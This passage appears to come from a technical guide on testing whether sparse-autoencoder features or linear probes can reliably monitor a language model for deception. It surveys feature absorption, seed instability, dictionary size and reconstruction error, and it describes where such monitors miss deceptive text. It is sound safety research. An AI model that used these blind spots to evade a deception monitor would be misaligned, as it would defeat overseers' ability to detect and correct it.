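A developer who finds an absorbing feature can add it to the monitor. If the feature also responds to honest text, as a phishing feature might respond to a security manual, it will cause false alarms. More importantly, each absorbing feature may cover only a small part of the concept, and the test reveals only those that matter for the examples in the test set. For first letters, the researchers could search the model's vocabulary for every word on which feature 6510 did not activate, but nobody has a comparable list of all the ways to deceive.

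## Repeat the check with other dictionary sizes and training runs

A recall figure for "the deception feature" applies only to the autoencoder it was measured on. A second autoencoder for the same language model, with more features or just a different random starting point, may have a deception feature that detects different lies, or may have none. Until the developer repeats the test on several autoencoders, nobody can tell how much of the figure reflects the language model and how much reflects one autoencoder's training run.

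### The London boroughs

A single feature can detect a concept only if the dictionary contains that feature. In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues looked for such features in families of concepts with well-known members. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on its last token, and had the model write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" was too broad to count for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" made the explanation just specific enough.

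Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million features. That is a generous estimate of recall, because a borough counted if a feature with the right explanation was active on a single prompt, even though the feature might miss most other mentions of the borough.

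Rarity explained much of why some concepts had no feature of their own. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team counted how often each name appeared in text like the autoencoders' training data. A concept was more than 50% likely to have its own feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of features that had not gone dead.

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | A concept has an even chance of a feature at about |
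|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | one mention per million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | one per 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | one per 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the share of dead features were the same as in the largest dictionary, the total would be nearly three billion. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

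Text about lying is common, so a general deception feature should easily exceed this threshold. Narrow kinds of deception are more doubtful. If a coding agent's false report of a passed test appeared once in 100 million tokens, probably none of these three dictionaries would have a feature for it. These predictions extrapolate from a rule based on things with one-word names, and deceptive text seldom contains the word "deception".

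Several broader features may together express a concept that has no feature of its own, as in Templeton and colleagues' New York City example, but such combinations are not always dependable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun with and without an adjective before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the shovel features should stay active and some features for yellow should join them. Wide enough autoencoders behaved this way in a toy model. In real language models, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's features, and the changes did not match how much a person would say the meaning had changed. A monitor that recognised deception from two broad features together could therefore lose one of them because of an irrelevant detail in the text.

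### Stitching two dictionaries together

A larger dictionary may contain concepts missing from the smaller one, or it may divide the same concepts more finely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases with a method called *SAE stitching*. They applied it to eight GPT-2 autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two from Gemma Scope.

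1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the feature *novel*. Otherwise, call it a *reconstruction* feature, meaning a version of something the smaller dictionary already has.
3. Add the novel features to the smaller autoencoder one by one, and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Swap in the reconstruction features, each time removing the old features that they resemble. Without the removal, the autoencoder would represent the same information twice.

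The larger of the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries had 1,536 features, 657 of which were novel relative to the smaller one. Adding these novel features to the smaller autoencoder cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger one. The smaller dictionary was missing information about these tokens, so no feature in it would have been a good monitor for "make sure".

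The split between novel and reconstruction features depends on the cut-off. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after looking at which features reduced the error, but the same method gave 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary, which ordinary splitting doesn't explain. Leask et al. illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, with two active for any shape. A large dictionary has room for a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it is sparser, with only one active per shape. But it has no feature for blue alone. If the three shapes are equally common, its best single feature for blue, such as "blue square", has a recall of one third. Similarly, a large dictionary might have features for lies about money and lies about health but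 none for lies in general.

### Taking a feature apart

To test whether features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions instead of on activation vectors. They call this second autoencoder a *meta-SAE*. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

The direction for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system split into pieces for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also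 resembled the features of ordinary autoencoders of about the same size.

The pieces explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so they describe only part of what the features contain. A developer could still use a meta-SAE to look for problems with the tracked feature. If the feature's direction split into dishonesty and finance, the developer should test the feature on lies that have nothing to do with finance.

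Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find *canonical* units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that the features of large ones can often be broken down, and that "the choice of dictionary size is subjective". They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all much smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, but nothing in their results suggests that adding more features would produce canonical units.

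They advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. A developer with labelled examples of deception can choose fairly objectively by comparing each size's recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The best size may well differ between concepts. When the same team used a single feature to predict labels on eight datasets, including the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text, accuracy rose and fell with dictionary size in ways that differed between datasets. The widest available dictionary is not a safe default, because wider dictionaries also tend to have less sensitive features and more absorption.

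### Same data, different seed

Two autoencoders with the same size, training data and settings can still differ. A number called the *seed* determines the random weights that training starts from, and the loss has many low points where training can end.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much this matters. Features come in no particular order, so they first matched the features of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature a different partner and maximizes the total similarity. They did this once with the encoder templates and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

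By this standard, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with four times as many features, for Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One seemed to represent abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to stray characters inside longer words. So even if a deception feature has a clear label, another training run might not have produced it.

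Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others.

| Study | Autoencoders | Test for a match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 features | Decoder | about 75% |
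| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

The type of autoencoder accounts for some of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Almost 10% of features were unstable in their main TopK autoencoders, compared with 0.3% in ReLU autoencoders with about as many active features. The ReLU autoencoders explained 83% of the variance, and the TopK autoencoders explained 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement in wider dictionaries and more after longer training. However, in the GPT-2 study, about 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

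The last column also mixes two standards. As in the phishing example, a decoder direction does not show when its feature is inactive, so features from two runs could have identical directions for deception and still fail to activate on different lies. The stricter figures are therefore more relevant to a claim about inactivity.

Agreement between seeds also depends on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 features active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Sparser dictionaries were therefore more stable, but in the earlier findings on recall they also had more splitting and absorption. A developer who chose a dictionary for its agreement between seeds might get one with the same large gaps in recall with every seed.

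### What changes between runs

In the GPT-2 study, the features that failed to reappear were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their descriptions were mostly about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while those of stable features were more often about phrases or meanings. Removing unstable features also did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones.

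This is mildly encouraging for a deception feature, since deception is a matter of meaning. But 0.44% is about one token in 230, and a feature for strategic lying would surely be active far less often. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were usually the ones with no counterpart.

Gerasimov and colleagues noticed that the unstable features of different runs filled much the same region of the activation space, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, because a plane can be divided in many equally good ways and different runs divided it differently. If a model represents kinds of deception in such a region, a feature might catch most omissions in one run, and half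 the omissions and some of the fabrications in the next.

However, a different feature may work equally well as a monitor. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and kept the other settings fixed. For one Gemma 2 model, only 2% of features closely matched those of a fully trained autoencoder after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the best single feature for a benchmark concept predicted it about as accurately at every amount of data, although it was often a different feature. The benchmark concepts are more ordinary than deception, but the result is a good reason to measure recall in each dictionary instead of searching for a match to the original feature.

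### When two features count as the same

A developer may still want to know whether the deception features of two runs are the same, perhaps to reuse what people have already learned about one of them. The answer can depend on whether the developer compares the features' directions or their activity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., November 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active in proportion to each other, even if both autoencoders reconstruct every vector exactly.

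They measure similarity of activity as

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\text{average of } f_j f_k}{\sqrt{(\text{average of } f_j^2)\,(\text{average of } f_k^2)}}$$

$\rho$ is 1 if the two activities are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active on the same token. An intermediate value can mean that the features match perfectly on part of the concept. Suppose one dictionary has a broad deception feature, and another has a feature with the same activity on omissions and zero activity elsewhere. If omissions account for a quarter of the broad feature's squared activity, $\rho$ is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

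Suvorikova and colleagues then compare whole dictionaries. They give each feature a mass proportional to its average squared activity, then find the way to move all the mass of one dictionary onto the other that keeps the total distance moved small, counting similar features as close together. A smoothing term spreads the mass out slightly. Each pair of features gets a share of the mass instead of a yes-or-no match.

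In one pair of features from a tiny model trained on children's stories, both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first feature's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's mass. The second also had other counterparts. A developer tracking the first feature should look at inputs that activate only the second, because some of them may be misses.

Rarely active features contribute disproportionately to the disagreement between runs, measured by how much change it takes to move one dictionary onto another. Across three somewhat larger models, the least active features, which together held about 10% of the total mass, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement. The most active features, which held half the mass, accounted for 16% to 29%. The disagreement can also depend on the text. In the tiny model, it was slightly higher for stories about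 family than for stories about animals. A match that holds on ordinary web text may therefore fail on deceptive transcripts, so the developer should compute it on those. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that even a match there doesn't establish that two features mean the same thing or affect the model in the same way.

### Running the recall test again

A reasonable plan uses three widths, two sparsity levels and three seeds, which makes 18 dictionaries. The definition of deception, the labelled examples, the rule for combining tokens and the tolerable false-alarm rate should stay the same for all 18.

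1. In each dictionary, choose a feature and set its threshold afresh, then measure its recall for each kind of deception on the same test examples.
2. Report all 18 results, or at least the lowest, the median and the highest, along with the settings that produced them.
3. List the deceptive examples that the chosen feature missed in every dictionary.

Reporting only the best result would overstate recall. Suppose all 18 features had a true recall of 70% and the developer tested each on a separate set of 300 deceptive examples. The highest measured recall would be about 75% on average, purely by chance. If the developer wants to use the best dictionary, they need to measure its recall again on new examples.

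Public collections make it easy to vary the width and the sparsity but not always the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so two of its dictionaries might agree partly because they started alike. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent gains of one method for making features more stable to shared starting weights. A developer may have to train new autoencoders to vary the seed. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that short training runs could give a first estimate of how much the results vary between seeds, although features for rare kinds of deception might need the full amount of data.

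Researchers can also build a dictionary from features that recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new autoencoder explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and its best single features were slightly more accurate on benchmark concepts (67.3% against 65.6%). This selection method could discard a rare feature for strategic lying, so the dictionary would need the same recall test as any other.

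### How far agreement can reassure

If recall is between 88% and 92% in all 18 dictionaries, the developer can rule out that the original figure was a fluke of one training run. If recall ranges from 40% to 90%, a developer who cites the 90% in a safety argument should explain why that dictionary deserves more trust than the rest.

Features from different dictionaries can have similar recall whether they miss the same examples or different ones. Suppose the chosen features from three dictionaries each miss 90 of 300 deceptive examples. If the misses were independent, all three features would miss only about 8 of the same examples. If they all miss the same 80, the dictionaries have a common gap, and reading those 80 examples may show what they have in common.

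The dictionaries are likely to share gaps because they reconstruct the same model's activations, with losses that favor the same shortcuts. Absorption can therefore remove phishing from the general feature in every run. The dictionaries are also usually trained on the same text. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, trained all their autoencoders on the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of the seed but does not test the effect of changing the data. If the training text contains almost no cases of an assistant misleading its own user, the frequency rule suggests that no seed will produce a feature for that behavior.

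The developer should therefore also vary the training text, for instance by adding transcripts of the model at work. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depended on its frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the language model's, because the two were so similar. If it depends on the autoencoder's data, adding relevant text could produce features for some of the concepts that have none under any seed.

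## Check what the autoencoder leaves unreconstructed

Some reconstruction error, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, always remains, however well the developer chooses the dictionary's size and training text. The language model's later layers use all of $\mathbf{x}$, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the model's signal for some kind of deception lay entirely in the error, a developer could monitor every feature in the dictionary and miss it.

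### Three parts of a probe score

A linear probe can measure how much of a concept lies in the error. It gives an activation vector the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's direction and $b$ is a constant. The activation vector is the sum of the decoder's constant vector $\mathbf{c}$, the contributions of the active features, and the error. The score therefore splits in the same way:

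$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = \underbrace{(b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{f_t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_t)}_{\text{tracked feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq t} f_j\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)}_{\text{other features}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_{\text{error}}$$

Here $t$ is the tracked feature. The bias is the same for every input, so only the other three terms can separate a deceptive input from an honest one. The equation is exact for any autoencoder, however well or poorly it reconstructs its input.

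Take two invented inputs, both deceptive, with a score of 3.0 after subtracting the bias.

| | Tracked feature | Other features | Error | Score less bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Second input | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The probe measures the concept as equally strong in both, but the tracked feature does not activate on the second. Feature splitting or absorption could explain the 1.8 in the second, and the developer can search for the features responsible. No feature accounts for the remaining 1.2.

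If the probe flags scores of 2.0 or more, it catches both inputs. When applied to the reconstructions alone, it catches the first (1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1) but misses the second (1.8). Even a monitor that added up the contributions of all the features with these weights would therefore miss the second input.

The error's share can be negative, which means that the features overshoot and the error corrects them. Shares of +1.2 on half the lies and −1.2 on the other half would misleadingly average zero, so the developer should look at the individual values as well as the mean. The share can also be positive for the harmless reason that the autoencoder shrinks its reconstructions. If every reconstruction is 10% too short, about 0.3 of a score of 3.0 ends up in the error, but the features still contain every kind of deception, only a little weaker.

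The split also depends on the probe. If $\mathbf{w}$ partly tracks talk of money, the error's share will include some of that too.

### How large the error is

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2}{\text{average of } |\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector. An autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

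The three sparse autoencoders published for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. Variance is measured in squared lengths, so at 35% the typical length of the error would be $\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 59%, of the typical distance between an activation vector and the average.

Public autoencoders for smaller models do somewhat better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 6 of the smallest Gemma 2 model, each with about 16,000 features. The dictionary with 38 features active on an average token left 22.6% of the variance unexplained. The one with 76 left 18.6%, so doubling the number of active features removed only about a sixth of the error.

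How much an autoencoder leaves unreconstructed also depends on which part of the model it is trained on. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders explained most of the variance in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They did notably worse on what the middle layers' MLP blocks, which process each token separately, add to that total. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the concepts there are more entangled.

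Another way to judge the error is to replace the language model's activation vectors with the reconstructions and see how much worse its predictions get. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier test on GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

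### Why variance explained is a poor guide to one concept

Variance explained is an average over all tokens and all directions, and a rare concept hardly affects it. Suppose that a concept is present on one token in 10,000, and that it accounts for 5% of the squared length of the activation vector there. An autoencoder that lost the concept completely would lose

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.000005$$

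of the variance. Its score might fall from 80% to 79.9995%. A developer who compared the two figures would see no difference, although one dictionary contains the concept and the other does not. The reverse can happen as well: a dictionary that explains only 65% of the variance may rebuild this one concept perfectly.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) shows that autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction quality can differ widely in how well a single feature predicts a label. The researchers trained three types of autoencoder on one layer of Qwen3-8B, each with 65,536 features. One was a standard type, and the other two used an encoder that compares directions by cosine similarity, so the length of the activation vector does not affect the match. The variance explained differed by at most 0.4% between the three. But when the researchers used a single feature to predict the labels in eight benchmark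 datasets, the standard autoencoder scored 0.667 on average and the other two 0.808 and 0.813. The gain varied across datasets, and none of the tests concerned deception.

When He et al. doubled the number of active features from 80 to 160, the variance explained barely changed, but the model generally predicted text better when running on the reconstructions. The error this removed was small, but it had evidently affected the model's predictions.

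### The "dark matter" study

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the most detailed study of the error itself. Engels and colleagues asked whether "dark matter", the variance that autoencoders fail to explain, has any structure. They used 329 public autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text.

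They first fitted the best linear map from the activation vector to the error, using 150,000 of the vectors, and tested it on the rest. There is a good reason to try this. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be a direction of length 1 for some concept, perpendicular to every decoder direction and to the model's other concepts. The reconstruction then never contains any of the concept, so the error contains all of it, and that part of the error is

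$$(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{g}$$

which is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$. An error made up of missing concepts should therefore be easy to predict. Mistakes in the encoder's choice of features should be much harder, because that choice depends on thresholds.

The map predicted about half of the error vector, according to the paper's abstract, with results for individual autoencoders ranging from 15% to 72%. It predicted less of the error for wider dictionaries and those with more active features, as one would expect if they were missing fewer concepts. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, so Engels and colleagues also checked whether the map was only undoing this shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation vector, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

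The *size* of the error was easier to predict. A linear probe on the activation vector explained over 90% of the variation in the error's squared length, according to the abstract, and between 70% and 95% across the individual autoencoders. Squared length is not usually a linear function, but it becomes one if each missing concept has a fixed strength whenever it is present. Suppose two missing concepts are perpendicular, $\mathbf{g}_1$ with strength 2 and $\mathbf{g}_2$ with strength 3, and the probe has the direction $2\mathbf{g}_1 + 3\mathbf{g}_2$. Its output equals the squared length in each case, which is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are.

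A developer who has the autoencoder can calculate the error directly and doesn't need to predict it. The results matter because they suggest that much of the error consists of ordinary concepts, each with its own direction, that the dictionary has not learned. Engels and colleagues did not identify these concepts, so we don't know whether deception is among them.

They also compared dictionaries of different sizes on the same tokens. The tokens that large dictionaries reconstructed badly were mostly ones that small dictionaries also reconstructed badly. If the tracked feature's misses fall on badly reconstructed tokens, a wider dictionary may therefore help less than the developer hopes.

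#### The nonlinear part

The linear map leaves a remainder, which Engels and colleagues call the *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers they examined, this error stayed a roughly constant share of the variance as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. The linear part of the error shrank. If these trends continue, adding features to the dictionary will eventually stop reducing the total error, and some will remain. The trend was less clear in other layers, where the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

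The researchers suspect that the nonlinear error consists largely of inaccuracies introduced by the autoencoder, and that it contains fewer unlearned concepts than the linear error. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 dictionary, in which the two parts were about the same size. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit the hypothesis but are small. An experiment with artificial data also supported it when the researchers built the data from a real dictionary's directions, but not when they used random directions.

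On average over ordinary text, the language model's predictions depend on both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding one part at a time back to the reconstruction and running the model on the result. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the linear part. More worryingly, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that a suppressed behaviour could return, mainly through the reconstruction error, while the chosen features stayed close to the values the researchers had set.

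#### Two attempts to shrink it

Engels and colleagues first tried a better encoder. An ordinary encoder computes every feature's activity in a single step, so it may produce a poor combination. They kept the decoder directions of several Gemma Scope dictionaries and replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, which searches for a good combination for each activation vector by adding one feature at a time. With the same number of active features, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They think the search mostly corrected easy mistakes such as shrinkage.

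The second attempt used information from earlier in the model. In Gemma 2, a layer's activation vector is the sum of the previous layer's vector and the outputs of two blocks, and each of these three components has its own autoencoders. The team tried to predict the error at layer 20 from those autoencoders' reconstructions. They could predict 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the component, and 6% to 10% of the total error. Using the layer 20 reconstruction, they could predict 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction.

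Neither method comes close to removing the error. The first result is more useful for a monitor because it suggests that the developer can't recover much of what is missing by choosing better features from the existing dictionary.

### Training on a single domain

If the linear error consists of concepts that did not fit in the dictionary, a dictionary covering fewer subjects should leave less of it. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed tested this with medicine. They trained autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of similar size.

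The medical autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general autoencoders at every level of sparsity, and their reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less. A linear map could also predict less of the remaining error. One would expect these results if the new features captured concepts that the general autoencoders left in the error.

The features were also closer to what a doctor would want to track. Those that O'Neill and colleagues list include one for infectious mononucleosis and one for the hair cells of the inner ear. Their list for a Gemma Scope dictionary on the same kind of text includes features for the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

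The equivalent for deception would be an autoencoder trained on transcripts of the model at work, preferably including many in which it misleads someone. O'Neill and colleagues mention similar evidence from earlier work, in which autoencoders trained on chat data had features for the model's refusal behaviour but those trained on general text had none.

Deception is a less natural domain than medicine, though. Medical questions are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, but a model can deceive someone about anything from tax law to test results, so the text can't be narrowed down in the same way. A dictionary trained mostly on known deceptions may also use up its features on the details of those scenarios. And the medical study measured reconstruction quality and how well descriptions predicted the features' activity, but not recall for a concept defined beforehand.

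### A certificate for the whole reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer one kind of guarantee, which a developer might prefer to a collection of measurements. Their framework uses measurements of the model running on reconstructions to put an upper limit on how badly the *original* model predicts text. If the limit is low enough to be informative, they count the autoencoder as faithful to the model's predictions.

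The limit, before an allowance for the finite size of the test sample, is

$$R(M) \;\le\; R(\text{proxy}) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

- $R(M)$ is the original model's average prediction loss, in bits per token.
- $R(\text{proxy})$ is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions, using only features from a pool that the researchers collected on a separate sample of text.
- $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model on reconstructions.
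- $\eta$ is the share of new text passages that need a feature from outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that one such passage could cause.

For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits, which add up to a limit of 7.17 bits. Allowing for sampling with 10,000 test passages raises the limit to 7.92 bits. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 16.97 bits, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count any limit below that as informative.

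Results for the same model differed greatly between layers. Its normal loss was 5.3 bits.

| Layer | Loss on reconstructions (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Limit with unlimited test data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.17 |

Layers 4 to 16 could not pass with any amount of test data, partly because later computation amplified small errors from early layers and partly because the reconstructions of early layers were worse to begin with. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used the same rule to choose active features in every autoencoder, whatever rule it had been trained with, which may account for some of the damage.

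A failed certificate is a useful warning. If the model can barely predict text from an autoencoder's reconstructions, developers have little reason to trust the autoencoder's features as a full account of what the model does at that layer. Many safety features, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, come from middle layers, so a developer should check the layer a feature comes from.

A passed certificate proves much less. The standard is low because the model only has to beat uniform guessing. At layer 30, the certificate passes even though the model's top prediction changes a third of the time. The certificate is also an average over ordinary web text, in passages of 32 tokens. If a kind of deception occurred in one passage in 10,000, and losing it raised the loss there by 5 bits, the average would rise by only 0.0005 bits. Variance explained has the same weakness. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal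 state that their certificate does not cover the meaning of individual features or their causal role, which is what an inactivity claim is about.

### The same probe on three vectors

To find out how much information about deception the reconstructions lose, the developer must reuse the labelled examples to train the same kind of probe separately on the activation vectors, their reconstructions and the errors.

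1. Compute $\mathbf{x}$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ for every labelled example, at the same layer and on the same tokens.
2. Train one probe on each, with identical settings and the same training examples.
3. Set each probe's threshold on honest examples, so that all three have the same false-alarm rate.
4. Measure recall on the held-out examples, separately for each kind of deception.

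The pattern of the three recall figures points to different problems. The figures below are invented.

| Activation vector | Reconstruction | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 4% | The features contain nearly all of the concept that the probe can detect. |
| 95% | 60% | 90% | Much of the concept is missing from the features. |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | Both contain it, perhaps because of shrinkage. |
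| 50% | 48% | 15% | The probe misses half the cases, so the test cannot locate them. |

In the first case, if the tracked feature still has a recall of 70%, other features probably capture the rest of the concept, and the developer should return to the checks for splitting and absorption.

The third case is easy to misread. If every reconstruction is 10% too short, the error is a small copy of the activation vector. A probe trained on the error can adapt to the smaller scale, so it will do as well as the probe on the activation vector, even though the features have lost nothing. High recall on the error is therefore evidence of a gap only if recall on the reconstruction is clearly lower. Splitting the original probe's score helps because it keeps $\mathbf{w}$ fixed and measures how much of the score is in the error, which would be about a tenth with shrinkage alone.

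Recall on the reconstruction can also be low even when the features capture the concept. The reconstruction has only as many numbers as the activation vector, a few thousand, while the dictionary may have a hundred thousand features, so adding up the features' contributions can hide a difference that is visible in their separate activities. Before concluding that the features lack the concept, the developer should train a fourth probe directly on the feature activities.

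Moustafa and colleagues made part of this comparison for deception. Their probes did about as well on feature activities as on activation vectors, so the features seem to have kept most of what the probes could use in their setting. But they did not train probes on the error, so their results can't show whether the signal for the lies that both kinds of probe missed was in the features, the error or neither.

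With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred deceptive examples, a probe can also fit its training data by chance. A simple control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the error probe. If the retrained probe does nearly as well on held-out examples, the test is flawed, most likely because versions of the same scenario appear in both the training and held-out sets.

The most useful output of the test is a list of the deceptive examples that the probe detects from the activation vector but misses from the reconstruction. If most of them are omissions, for example, the developer can add transcripts with omissions to the autoencoder's training text, or allow more active features per token, and repeat the comparison. If the gap remains, tracking other features from that dictionary is unlikely to close it, and the developer would have to monitor the activation vectors directly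 for that kind of deception.

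## Decide whether to monitor one feature, several features or a probe

After the earlier checks, the developer has labelled examples of deception and a linear probe trained on them. The developer has already used the probe to evaluate the feature, and might reasonably monitor with the probe instead of the feature. The main options differ in what they need labels for and in what a person can inspect. A *dense probe* here means a linear probe on the whole activation vector.

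| Monitor | Labelled examples needed for | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Choice of feature, threshold, recall | The texts that activate it |
| Several features, alarm on any | The same, for the whole set | Which feature raised the alarm, and its texts |
| $k$-sparse probe | The same, plus $k$ weights | The $k$ features and their weights |
| Dense probe | Thousands of weights, threshold, recall | The texts with the highest scores |

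Training an autoencoder takes no labels, which people often count as an advantage of using its features. Most of that advantage disappears for an inactivity claim, because measuring recall requires labelled examples. Features might still have some advantage when examples are scarce, since a few hundred positives are enough to test one feature but few for fitting a probe's thousands of weights. Researchers also hoped that a handful of meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of input. Several teams have tested both possibilities.

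### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

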